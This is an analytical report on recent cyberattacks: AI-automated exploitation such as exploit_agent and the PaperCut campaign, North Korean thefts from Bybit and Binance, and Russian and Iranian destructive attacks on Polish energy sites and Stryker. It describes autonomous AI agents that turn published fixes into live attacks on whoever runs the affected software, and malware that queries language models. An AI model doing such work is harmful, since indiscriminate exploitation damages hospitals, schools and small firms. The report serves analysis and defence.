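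But Clark also said that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent logged in to the database with an administrator's password that it hadn't taken from the victim's systems, so somebody had probably stolen it earlier. Clark's term "end-to-end" covers only what happened after these steps, while Google's claim about exploit_agent includes finding the flaw.

If DIVD was right that an agent acted autonomously, and if the agent found the two zero-days itself, the DIVD attack automated something harder than exploit_agent did. But the attacker might have found or bought the flaws beforehand.

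As of its September report, Google hadn't seen anyone run a fully autonomous system for finding and exploiting zero-days against real targets, according to CyberInsider. The November finding, exploit_agent, was new, but it wasn't such a system, because it works from published fixes and so exploits flaws that the software makers already know about.

It is also unclear how much of the damage exploit_agent did by itself. Vanderlee said attackers used such automation to gain access to organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described a system set up to go from a published fix to "an attempted break-in". The stolen data on the server shows the operators had victims, but some of it could have come from the password-guessing scripts, which a person may have run.

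The exploit_agent system is probably the first known to automate the whole path from a fix to an attack. It wasn't the first fully automated attack, because WannaCry had already spread around the world without anyone directing it. But WannaCry could use only the exploits its makers had given it, while exploit_agent could add a new one whenever a software maker published a fix.

### PaperCut and the victims nobody chose

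A campaign against PaperCut's printer management software better shows the harm this kind of speed can do. In late August, attackers used two flaws in the software as zero-days. Riley reports that within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits. Four days after disclosure, an attacker began a mass campaign, probably using exploits built with the help of AI.

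*Agents Gone Wild*, by GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, counts 440 compromised PaperCut installations in 48 countries. The attacker compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, counts organisations rather than installations, and the total is lower because some organisations had more than one server. In at least one case, the attacker went from the first foothold to control of the domain within minutes.

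*PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the attacker as a suspected Russian speaker. *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries* (Ticong, 2026) reports that nearly half of the servers belonged to educational organisations. The most likely reason is that schools and universities print a lot and many of them use PaperCut, so the attacker may not have targeted education deliberately.

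Some ransomware groups tell their affiliates to spare schools, but that rule applies to attackers who choose their victims. A mass attack on one program hits whoever runs it and hasn't yet installed the fix. An attacker could remove schools from the target list first, but that would take time while potential victims are installing the fix, and the only benefit might be less attention from the police.

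The furniture wholesaler could become a victim in the same way, just because its web shop runs the same software as thousands of others.

### Twenty-two zero-days in August

Google counted an average of eight exploited zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then 22 in August. These zero-days are separate from the flaws that exploit_agent identifies from fixes.

The August figure is too high to put down to ordinary luck. Zero-days don't turn up independently, but if they did, at a steady 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would come about once in 37 years. Attackers often need two flaws to complete one attack, as they did with PaperCut, and a single well-equipped group can use several in the same month. Anyone looking for an unusual month can also always find one.

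More attackers finding flaws with AI is the obvious explanation, but there are at least three others:

- **Better detection.** A zero-day enters the count only if somebody notices the attack. More investigators are looking, many of them with AI tools, and attackers who use noisy agents are easier to catch.
- **More fixes.** When a software maker repairs hundreds of flaws at once, investigators can search old records for attacks that used them. Some of those flaws turn out to have been zero-days that nobody had noticed.
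- **Using exploits before they expire.** Someone who has kept a zero-day secret for years may now expect the software maker's AI to find the flaw soon. It makes sense to use the exploit while it still works.

Under the first two explanations, the count could double without any increase in attacks. Under the third, attacks would rise, but AI would have helped the attackers only indirectly. Google's figures alone don't show which explanation is right, and they don't separate criminals from spies, who also use zero-days.

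Better detection could easily explain the rise from eight to 11. It is a less convincing explanation for a sudden doubling, because investigators don't usually become twice as good in a month. The age of the attacks when investigators found them would help show the cause. If most of the August zero-days had been in use for a year, detection had probably improved, but if most were only days old, attackers were probably finding or using more of them. The August figure is only a warning sign until there are several more months of figures.

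#### Hundreds of exploits, most of them broken

Evidence from October suggests otherwise. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

The PaperCut researchers had working exploits within a day, so the speed of AI wasn't the problem. They were professionals who could presumably test each attempt on a copy of the software and tell the model what had gone wrong. Many of the people who posted PHP exploits may have published the model's first answer. Writing something that looks like an exploit now takes almost no effort, but a person or system still has to test whether it works.

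This is somewhat reassuring, but attackers need only one of the hundreds of exploits to work, because they can copy it. exploit_agent also ran its exploits automatically, so it could in principle find out which ones worked by trying them on real websites. The operator loses little from a failed attempt, which may still crash an online shop.

The broken exploits waste defenders' time too, because security teams have to check which exploits work. A small company that tests its own server with a broken exploit may wrongly conclude that the server is safe.

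### What criminals no longer need to buy

Until recently, a criminal who wanted an exploit for a newly fixed flaw had to write it, buy it or wait until someone published one. Costello told Information Age that AI makes this work cheaper for small gangs, which might once have had to hire an expert. The specialists who studied fixes to ordinary web software in order to write exploits probably have the most to lose.

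Sellers at the top of the market are safer. Peter Williams's contracts promised him more than $4 million for eight exploit components, or about half a million dollars each. Buyers pay that much for an exploit that works reliably and unnoticed against a well-protected target. exploit_agent attacked websites and was noisy, so it doesn't compete with such exploits. A spy service trying to read a minister's phone would still need a specialist.

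AI could raise or lower the price of the most expensive zero-days. A buyer may refuse to pay half a million dollars for one if the software maker, using AI, is likely to find and fix the flaw within weeks. But if AI helps eliminate the easy flaws, the few that remain may become more expensive. Too little information about prices is public to tell which effect is larger.

Even at the bottom of the market, criminals may start paying for reliability. With hundreds of broken PHP exploits in circulation, a seller can offer something useful by testing one and showing that it works. Testing takes less work than finding the flaw and writing the exploit from scratch, so it should also cost less.

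Attackers can now get some expertise for free. In its May report, Google described attackers testing an add-on for an AI coding tool that contained lessons from more than 85,000 real flaws, which a Chinese bug-reporting site had collected between 2010 and 2016. The add-on steers the model towards the mistakes an experienced tester would look for. A beginner could install it in minutes, but checking the model's findings would still take some skill.

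Criminals have to pay for access to the models or steal it. The same report describes services that give attackers anonymous access to premium models, partly by repeatedly creating new accounts for the free trials. ITPro reports that in April an attacker used hijacked cloud accounts to rent powerful AI chips at the victim's expense. Attackers like these may now pay a reseller of AI accounts instead of a specialist, or pay nothing.

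When exploits are easier to produce, criminals also have more stolen access to sell. *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that TeamPCP, a criminal group that hides password-stealing programs in software that developers download, either sells what it steals or works with ransomware and extortion groups. The group doesn't have to choose target companies in advance, because its first victims are whoever installs the software. A partner can later search what was stolen for companies that might pay.

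In this arrangement, a buyer who arrives after the break-in may be the first person to consider who the victim is. If the buyer decides that a hospital isn't worth the trouble, the hospital avoids a ransom demand, but the seller still has its passwords and can offer them to someone else.

Mass exploitation suits attackers who don't care whom they hit. A spy who wants one ministry's mail gains little from breaking into 400 print servers, and a ransomware group that wants to avoid hospitals has to check its targets first. Google's description of exploit_agent includes no such check between drafting an exploit and using it.

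## North Korea, a state that steals for revenue

Like many states, North Korea steals companies' secrets, but it also steals their money. In *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, TRM Labs, a firm that traces stolen cryptocurrency, counts 100 thefts by the country's hackers since 2017. It attributes to these hackers 85 per cent of the cryptocurrency that hackers stole worldwide in the first ten months of 2026.

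### Why the government needs the money

The United Nations has sanctioned North Korea since its first nuclear test in 2006. In 2017 it banned most of the country's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and told other governments to send North Korean workers home within two years. North Korea still needs foreign currency to buy what it can't make, but few foreign banks will deal with it. Cryptocurrency is useful because its owner can move it without a bank. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *Five things to know about North Korea’s TraderTraitor hackers* (2026) say that cybercrime brings in money quickly despite sanctions, and that the state spends it on weapons research and procurement.

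Other governments have little left to threaten North Korea with. Sanctions already cover most of its legal trade, and American indictments have little effect on hackers American police can't reach. Unlike Russian-speaking ransomware groups, these hackers also have no reason to fear their own police.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. According to Fortune (2026), they began by compromising the laptop of a software developer at an outside platform that Bybit relied on and stealing the developer's credentials. The platform was Safe, whose software Bybit's managers used to approve transfers.

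Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and several people had to sign each transfer. On 21 February they signed what looked like a routine transfer, but hackers had altered the web page where they checked the details, and their signatures gave the hackers control of the wallet. CryptoSlate's *FBI confirms North Korea-backed Lazarus hackers stole $1.5 billion from Bybit* reports that both companies blamed the Lazarus Group, a common name for North Korea's state hackers.

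Requiring several signatures protects against one dishonest or careless person, but it gave Bybit much less protection because all the signers relied on the same altered page.

On 26 February, five days after the theft, the FBI attributed it to North Korea and called the hackers TraderTraitor. It published addresses that held the stolen money but little of the evidence for its conclusion. By 4 March the thieves had converted about 83 per cent of the money into bitcoin, according to Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and other companies had frozen only 3 per cent.

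### The Binance theft

North Korea has a budget to fund every year, so it has a reason to keep stealing even after a $1.5 billion theft, when a criminal gang might have retired. On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Two days later the FBI said that North Korea "was responsible" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The Justice Department also attributed the theft to North Korean actors on 23 November, when it went to court to recover part of the money (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency*, 2026). North Korea denies the accusation.

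Binance says that in June an engineer on its wallet team downloaded malware disguised as an AI coding tool. The company caught this and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had learned who the engineer's colleagues were. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September one of the hackers, posing as a project director at a non-existent company, contacted another engineer who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

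Binance's endpoint protection software missed it. On 20 October the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to make the exchange's signing service approve their transfers.

Most of the money left Binance in about 20 minutes. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the first transfers, of almost $400 million, set off an alert. But Binance had no procedure for cancelling the access and had to devise one while another $1.4 billion in bitcoin, and then the rest, left.

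Binance says it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts that year. A company that stops 57 attempts and misses one has stopped 98 per cent of them, which is too low a rate for guarding billions of dollars that can be transferred out in minutes.

In September 2024 the FBI had advised companies with access to a lot of cryptocurrency to let their computers run only approved programs. That might have stopped the coding test, but the rule is awkward for programmers, who run new code all day.

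### Moving the money

The thieves laundered the Binance money fast. Elliptic, another tracing firm, counted about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions within days, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that rate, going through 12,000 wallets takes about three and a half days without a break, so a program must have made most of the transfers.

North Korea may not have been running the laundering itself. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX, told Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that someone freezes the money. If so, North Korea has largely solved the laundering problem that limits many criminals.

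Even so, cryptocurrency companies froze nearly $2.7 billion, more than 40 per cent of the total. Much of it was in stablecoins, digital tokens that are tied to a currency such as the dollar and that their issuers can block. TRM Labs says the $2.4 billion the thieves still held was in assets with no issuer to freeze them. Greig (2026) reports in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* that by 12 November a court had authorised the Justice Department to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion.

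### How much North Korea steals in a year

The annual totals depend heavily on one theft in each year.

| | 2025 | 2026, to 30 October |
|---|---|---|
| Total stolen in cryptocurrency | $2.02 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Largest theft | Bybit, $1.46 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion |
| Everything else | $0.56 billion | $1.04 billion |

The comparison is rough because the 2025 figures come from CrowdStrike, as reported by Fortune, and the 2026 figures come from TRM Labs. It still suggests that the smaller thefts have nearly doubled, a much smaller rise than the headline totals imply. A third firm, Chainalysis, counts more than $13 billion since 2021, while TRM Labs counts slightly less over a longer period.

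Chainalysis also reports that the average loss per attack rose from $50 million in 2021 to $185 million in 2026. If its 2026 total is close to TRM Labs' figure, there were about 40 attacks, and excluding the one on Binance, they averaged about $27 million. The typical theft may therefore have become smaller.

### Workers hired under false names

North Koreans also take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and send most of their pay to the state. UN investigators estimated in 2024 that these jobs earned $250 million to $600 million a year. In one case, Christina Chapman, an American, kept company laptops at her home in Arizona so that the workers using them appeared to be in the United States. The scheme affected 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million, and in July 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

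The employer gives such a worker a laptop and a login, so the worker doesn't need to break in. Fortune (2025) reports that some of those hired by cryptocurrency companies later caused large breaches.

This is probably the North Korean operation most likely to reach the furniture wholesaler. The company has no cryptocurrency worth stealing, but it might well advertise for a remote developer for its web shop. An operative who got the job would have good reason to do the work properly and keep drawing the salary. But the FBI warned in January 2025 that some of these workers, once discovered, had threatened to publish their employers' data or code unless they were paid.

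### Ransomware against hospitals

In July 2024 American prosecutors announced charges against Rim Jong Hyok, whom they accuse of working for Andariel, a hacking unit of North Korea's military intelligence agency. They say the unit encrypted a Kansas hospital's servers in May 2021, and the hospital paid about $100,000 after more than a week without them. A medical provider in Colorado paid a similar amount. Launderers in China converted some of the ransom money into yuan, and someone withdrew it from a cash machine near a bridge to North Korea.

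According to the indictment, the unit spent ransom money on servers for its spying. Its targets included American defence contractors, two US Air Force bases, NASA's inspector general and an energy company in China, North Korea's most important ally. It took more than 30 gigabytes of data from one of the defence contractors.

No court has tested these allegations, because Rim is not in custody. If they are true, they are strong evidence that little restrains Andariel. The unit was allegedly willing to disable a hospital for a week to cover some of its running costs, even though the payments were tiny compared with the cryptocurrency thefts. It also allegedly attacked a target in a powerful neighbouring country.

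### What evidence is there of AI use?

In August 2025 Anthropic, which could see the requests made to Claude, reported that North Koreans who had fraudulently obtained remote jobs depended on it to write code and communicate with colleagues. Some apparently couldn't have done the work without it. With AI, the state can therefore place more people in such jobs, because they no longer need years of training as programmers.

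The other strong case concerns Andariel, which Google calls APT45. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that the unit had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws one after another and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks this gave APT45 more exploits than it could practically have managed without AI. Google doesn't connect these exploits to any particular victim, but prosecutors accuse the unit of attacking hospitals, which often run old software, so exploits for known flaws could be very useful to it.

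Microsoft's finding that two North Korean groups use Artex suggests that some have also moved on to AI agents.

Figures on false job applicants are less reliable. In *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026), Vijay Balasubramaniyan, who runs the voice security company Pindrop, says that North Koreans made up 1 in 343 applications to its customers last year and 1 in 47 this year. He attributes this sevenfold rise to cheap AI video and audio tools. But Pindrop sells protection against fake voices, and its customers are probably companies that already had reason to worry. Pindrop may also have become better at spotting the applicants.

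No direct evidence shows that the Binance hackers used AI models of their own. Some experts infer it from the complexity and precision of recent attacks, but Constantin (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed it, despite the headline *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*. The hackers did use an internal AI tool, but it belonged to Binance. The speed of the laundering isn't good evidence either, since an ordinary program can move money every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder, Tom Robinson, thought the laundering was more likely automated with human oversight than run by an AI agent.

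### What would more capability add?

North Korea's hackers probably have the least to gain from AI in deception, because they are already so good at it. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* reports that TraderTraitor stole $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin in 2024 after tricking its target with a fake pre-employment test. Much the same trick worked at Binance two years later. AI could still make each attempt less work, for example by working out which of a thousand engineers might be looking for a new job. Binance stopped 57 attempts, but a smaller exchange might not stop half as many.

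Exploits would increase the threat further. An engineer can refuse a fake interview, but an attacker can use a zero-day in an exposed server without anyone making a mistake. If AI made such flaws easy to find, even a company with perfectly trained staff could have its money stolen.

AI agents could also shorten the time hackers spend inside a network. At Binance, hackers took over the wallet developers' systems nine days before the theft, and a security team could have noticed the intrusion in that time. An agent might have needed only hours. However, today's agents tend to create a lot of detectable activity, and hackers with a chance at $6 billion can take their time.

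More capable AI wouldn't necessarily help North Korean hackers rob banks. Claims Journal's *North Koreans Seen as Likely Hackers in Massive Binance Heist* (2026) quotes Brian Peretti, a former US Treasury technology chief, who doesn't see how anyone could move $6 billion out of a bank. The sending and receiving banks both check large transfers, and those checks still apply after a hacker has broken in. In 2016, North Korean hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million.

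For ordinary companies, the bigger change would be in ransomware. TraderTraitor has little reason to attack the furniture wholesaler, since five thefts account for $9.1 billion of TRM Labs' $12.8 billion total. Andariel has allegedly attacked hospitals for ransoms of about $100,000 each, which the wholesaler could probably pay. If agents did most of the work, Andariel could attack many more companies of that size without hiring anyone.

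### Does a thief want the victim's systems working?

North Korea has a reason to limit the damage it does to an exchange, because it can't steal from one that has stopped working. The two largest thefts fit this. Bybit stayed open, and Binance resumed deposits and withdrawals within days and promised to cover its customers' losses. The Binance hackers used a self-destruct mechanism, but Binance says it destroyed the hackers' own tools and traces.

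The protection lasts only until the thieves have taken the money, which took about 20 minutes at Binance. After that, they don't need the company to survive. DMM Bitcoin, for example, announced in December 2024 that it would close.

Destruction can also help hackers steal. In 2020 American agencies said North Korean hackers had crashed thousands of computers and servers at a bank in Chile to distract staff from fraudulent transfers. In ransomware attacks, such as the one in Kansas, victims pay because of the damage. North Korea's WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals but earned very little money.

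North Korea's hackers take orders from a government that sometimes has political reasons, not just financial ones, to wreck a company. The FBI blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which hackers published the company's private emails and wiped thousands of its computers, apparently over a comedy about killing the country's leader. A criminal gang would have had little reason to do that without a ransom.

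## Russian and Iranian attacks meant to destroy

North Korea has sometimes wrecked companies' systems, but it mostly steals. Russia and Iran have often attacked companies just to do damage, as Russia did with NotPetya. The hackers behind two later attacks did not ask for money. In December 2025 Russian hackers tried to destroy equipment at Polish power and heating sites, and in March 2026 hackers linked to Iran erased tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, an American medical-device maker.

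### The attack on Polish energy sites

The Polish attack came on 29 December, during snowstorms and low temperatures. It targeted at least 30 wind and solar farms, two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber response teams, compares the attack to arson.

At the farms, the attackers got in through devices that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway. These devices accepted logins from the internet without a second login step, and companies in the industry often use the same passwords at several sites. The attackers then attacked the equipment that links each farm to the grid operator. Many of these devices still had their default passwords. The attackers put corrupted software on some controllers, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others.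 They also reset communication devices and changed the passwords to slow repairs.

Grid operators could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska thinks the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, though even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

The larger heating plant serves nearly half a million customers. An intruder had been in its network between March and July 2025 and had stolen its database of login credentials, though CERT Polska couldn't confirm that this was the same attacker. On 29 December the attacker used control of the domain to send a wiper, DynoWiper, to the plant's computers. The antivirus software missed it, but the plant's EDR software blocked it when it started changing the EDR's decoy files. By then DynoWiper was running on more than 100 machines. The attacker sent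 a modified version later that day, but it failed too.

The smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people, did stop working briefly. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers got from a wind farm into a private mobile network that the grid operator used to communicate with its equipment. A configuration mistake let any device on that network contact any other, including a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password. Eleven days after they began scanning the network, the attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded backups quickly enough that no customer lost heat or electricity.

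The plant at first blamed contractors doing maintenance that day, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks. Companies elsewhere may have blamed similar attacks on an engineer's mistake.

#### Which Russian agency?

Investigators agree that the attackers were Russian but disagree about which group they belonged to. CERT Polska found that the hacked servers and routers used in the attack largely match those of a group called Static Tundra. In July 2026 Britain and EU governments blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. Holyrood reports that Britain treats Static Tundra as another name for Centre 16.

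Two security companies suspect Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU. ESET, whose software blocked DynoWiper at the larger plant, attributes the wiper with medium confidence to Sandworm, the GRU unit behind NotPetya. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes the attack with moderate confidence to Electrum, a group that overlaps with Sandworm.

Both answers may be partly right. ESET attributes only the wiper to Sandworm and says another group may have provided the access, as one did for Sandworm in Ukraine in 2025. CERT Polska also noticed similarities between DynoWiper and Sandworm's earlier tools, but thought they were too weak to identify the attacker.

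The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* says the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity. That is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's account, which says the larger plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers and the grid was never at risk. The UK government may have confused heat with electricity, or it may have relied on evidence it hasn't published.

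### The attack on Stryker

Stryker makes implants, surgical robots and hospital beds. Cybersecurity Dive reports that on 11 March 2026 attackers used Microsoft Intune to erase data from thousands of the company's devices. Intune lets a company manage its computers and phones remotely and erase any that are lost. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* describes how the attackers took over administrators' accounts, created new ones with full powers and sent the erase command.

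The best available count is nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, or more than 400 a minute. SOCRadar attributes this count to an unnamed source quoted by BleepingComputer. Handala, the self-described activist group that claimed the attack, put the number at more than 200,000 systems, according to Whooley (2026).

Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) said at first that the company had found no malware. On 23 March it added that the attackers had used a malicious file to hide what they were doing, and that the file couldn't spread.

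Accounts conflict on whether data was stolen. Handala claimed to have taken 50 terabytes, and The Record reports that the group posted information stolen from the company. Paubox reports that investigators found no sign that any data had left the company.

The attack disrupted Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping around the world. Sales staff took some orders by hand, and Britain's National Health Service set up a temporary ordering system. Stryker's products kept working, but hospitals rescheduled some operations because custom-made implants would arrive late. By about 10 April the company had restored its operations, though it said the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter earnings.

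Emergency care may have suffered too. Rafati writes in *FBI Seizes MOIS Leak Sites After Handala Attack Hit Hospitals* that prosecutors reported disruption at hospitals in Maryland. Stryker says its system for sending patient data from emergency crews to hospitals kept working, but that some hospitals may have stopped using it for a time. If so, at least some of the disruption came from hospitals' precautions.

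#### The link to the war

The attack came eleven days after the war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) called it potentially the first major cyber disruption of an American organisation since the US and Israeli strikes on Iran. Handala said it was retaliating for cyberattacks on the "Axis of Resistance", meaning Iran and its allies.

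On 19 March the Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites it said belonged to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. On one of them, Handala had claimed a "destructive malware attack" on an American medical technology company. The department didn't name Stryker, but the date and description match the attack on it. The FBI linked the four sites through Iranian internet addresses, shared leak sites and similar methods. This is fairly strong evidence that the ministry ran Handala's publicity, but less direct evidence about who erased the devices, though nobody has offered a better explanation than Handala's own claim.

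### Why attack private companies?

Companies run much of what a country needs in a war, and they are usually easier to break into than its armed forces. Dragos points out that small energy sites have little money for security, often use identical equipment and may be too small to fall under the rules for large power stations. An attacker who works out how to damage one site can repeat the attack at others with the same equipment.

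In other cases, the attackers want to punish a company or get public attention. In 2012 a wiper destroyed data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. In 2014 Iranian hackers wiped computers at the casino company Las Vegas Sands, whose owner, Sheldon Adelson, had suggested dropping a nuclear bomb in the Iranian desert as a warning. Stryker had bought an Israeli implant maker in 2019, and that link to Israel may have been enough for Handala to target it.

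Attackers choose some victims because they are easy to reach. The Polish manufacturer had no link to the energy companies, and CERT Polska calls it an opportunistic target. Someone had stolen its firewall settings and posted them on a criminal forum. The furniture wholesaler, with a firewall it hasn't updated for years, could easily be in the same position, even though a foreign government would have no other reason to attack it.

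### False activists and hired criminals

Handala lets Iran frighten people publicly while denying responsibility. During the war it published the names of about 190 people it linked to the Israeli army or government, and the Justice Department says someone using Handala's email account offered $250,000 for the murder of two critics of Iran. The persona is also easy to replace. CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026) reports that Handala's site was back online a day after the U.S. seized its domains.

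Russia also uses real criminals. The UK government says a GRU unit worked with cybercriminals to recruit hackers from Russian universities. It also says Russia has spied on targets using passwords stolen by Lumma Stealer, criminal malware with at least 2,100 recent victims in Britain. *Cyber / Russia*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), describes intelligence agencies, criminals, self-proclaimed activists and private companies as a single "ecosystem".

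Outsiders give a state more hackers and some deniability, but it can't supervise them as closely as its own officers, and amateurs who want to impress their sponsor may take risks that a professional would avoid. In December 2025 American prosecutors said the GRU had founded and funded a supposed activist group, CyberArmyofRussia_Reborn. A year earlier, the group had attacked a meat-processing plant in Los Angeles for no obvious military purpose, spoiling thousands of pounds of meat and causing an ammonia leak.

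### What changes in a war

Fear of retaliation restrains a state only if retaliation would make its situation noticeably worse. American forces were already attacking Iran when Handala hit Stryker, so the threat of new sanctions or indictments can't have been much of a deterrent. But Iran had been willing to destroy companies' data for years before the war, and it attacked Saudi Aramco and Las Vegas Sands in peacetime. War probably made it attack more often and choose American targets more readily.

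War also gives attackers military reasons to accept collateral damage. An hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's armed forces used the network, but so did a German wind turbine maker, which lost remote contact with about 5,800 turbines.

Russia is not at war with Poland, a NATO member, so fear of retaliation should have been stronger there. That fear didn't prevent the attack, and Britain and the EU responded jointly nearly seven months later with sanctions and a public accusation. Russia may have expected such a response and decided it was acceptable.

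### How Russian and Iranian hackers use AI

AI played a small part in the Polish attack and has no known part in the attack on Stryker.

At the Polish manufacturer, the attackers used a second wiper, which CERT Polska calls LazyWiper. An AI model probably wrote the part that overwrites files, because its style differs from the rest and its comments make little sense. The code skipped parts of each file, apparently to save time, but in a way that made it slower than overwriting everything. CERT Polska couldn't use LazyWiper to identify the attackers, because code like this has no distinctive features.

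Some of the destruction at the farms was automated, but it looks like the work of an ordinary script. The script went through devices in order of network address and stopped attacking a section of the network after one failure, where an AI agent would probably have tried something else.

Most of the other evidence on Russia concerns spying. In July 2025 Ukraine's cyber response team described malware called LAMEHUG, which it linked with moderate confidence to APT28, a GRU hacking group. Once on a victim's computer, LAMEHUG used an open-weight Chinese model to write the commands for collecting documents. Google later called this the first malware it had seen query a language model during a live operation. Anthropic's reports also describe a Russian espionage group that used Claude.

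In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it tracked, mainly for research, phishing and propaganda. MuddyWater, which works for the same ministry as Handala, asked Gemini for help with malware. The group pasted in code that revealed the address of its control server, which helped Google disrupt the operation.

The closest match to the Polish attack is a case OpenAI reported in October 2024. CyberAv3ngers, a persona of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, had asked ChatGPT about industrial controllers, including their default passwords. OpenAI thought the answers gave the group little it couldn't have found with a search engine. In Poland, default passwords were enough to wreck equipment at dozens of sites, so an attacker may not need very clever answers from AI.

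### What a careful state operation looks like

Some governments say they attack computer systems responsibly. In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive operations, says its work is accountable, precise and calibrated. Accountable means that the force follows the law and answers to ministers and Parliament. Precise means that its operations affect the intended target at the intended time, and calibrated means that it considers how strong the effect will be and how the adversary may react. Outsiders can't check much of this because the operations are secret.

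Perri Adams, Dave Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work proposed more technical rules in *Responsible Cyber Offense* (2021). They wrote it after Chinese hackers left thousands of mail servers with backdoors that criminals could also use. They want states to test tools before use, keep automated attacks from hitting targets indiscriminately and prevent anyone else from using the access they create.

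The Polish attack met some of these technical standards. DynoWiper couldn't spread by itself, so it could reach only machines that the attackers had chosen. ESET found signs that they may have tested it on virtual machines first. The Stryker attack was also limited, because Intune can erase only devices that a company has enrolled. Both attacks were better contained than NotPetya.

But the Russians aimed at a heating plant in freezing weather, and Handala aimed at a company that supplies hospitals. Even a precise attack on such a target can hurt a lot of people. Neither Russia nor Iran has shown any sign that a court or parliament reviews its attacks. The Polish manufacturer was only a target of opportunity.

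#### Stuxnet

If "lower restraint" described only America's adversaries, destructive operations that reports attribute to the United States and Israel should look clearly different from theirs. Stuxnet does in some ways. The worm damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, by changing how fast they spun. The New York Times reported in 2012 that it was a joint American and Israeli operation, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

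Stuxnet's makers tried unusually hard to limit the damage. The destructive part ran only if it found the specific arrangement of industrial equipment used at Natanz. Each infected USB stick could pass the worm on to only three computers, and the worm was set to stop spreading on 24 June 2012.

Stuxnet still escaped, and by September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40 per cent of them outside Iran. The American oil company Chevron was among those that found it, and said it had done no harm. But companies had to remove it, and criminals learned from it. Kaspersky reported in 2017 that attackers were still widely exploiting one of the Windows flaws that Stuxnet had used.

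#### Predatory Sparrow

Predatory Sparrow makes it harder to argue that restraint follows national lines. Like Handala, it presents itself as an independent group of activists. Israel has never admitted a connection, but in 2021 American defence officials told the New York Times that Israel was behind one of the attacks the group had claimed. That attack disabled the payment system at Iran's roughly 4,300 petrol stations.

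In June 2022 the group published a video of molten metal spilling and catching fire at an Iranian steelworks, and said it had taken care to protect innocent people. When it attacked petrol stations again in December 2023, it said it had warned the emergency services beforehand and deliberately left some stations working. Both accounts come from the group itself, but few other attackers claim to take such precautions.

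During Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, the group said it had destroyed data at Bank Sepah, a state bank linked to the Iranian military, and some customers couldn't use their accounts. The next day it took about $90 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Nobitex and sent the money to addresses from which nobody could recover it. Nobitex had millions of Iranian customers with no obvious part in the war.

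| Operation | Limits built into the attack | Main target | Known harm to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Damaged only matching equipment, but spread by itself | A state nuclear plant | Thousands of infected computers, with little reported damage |
| Predatory Sparrow, 2021–2023 | Claimed warnings, and some petrol stations spared | Petrol stations and steelmakers | Drivers across Iran struggled to buy fuel |
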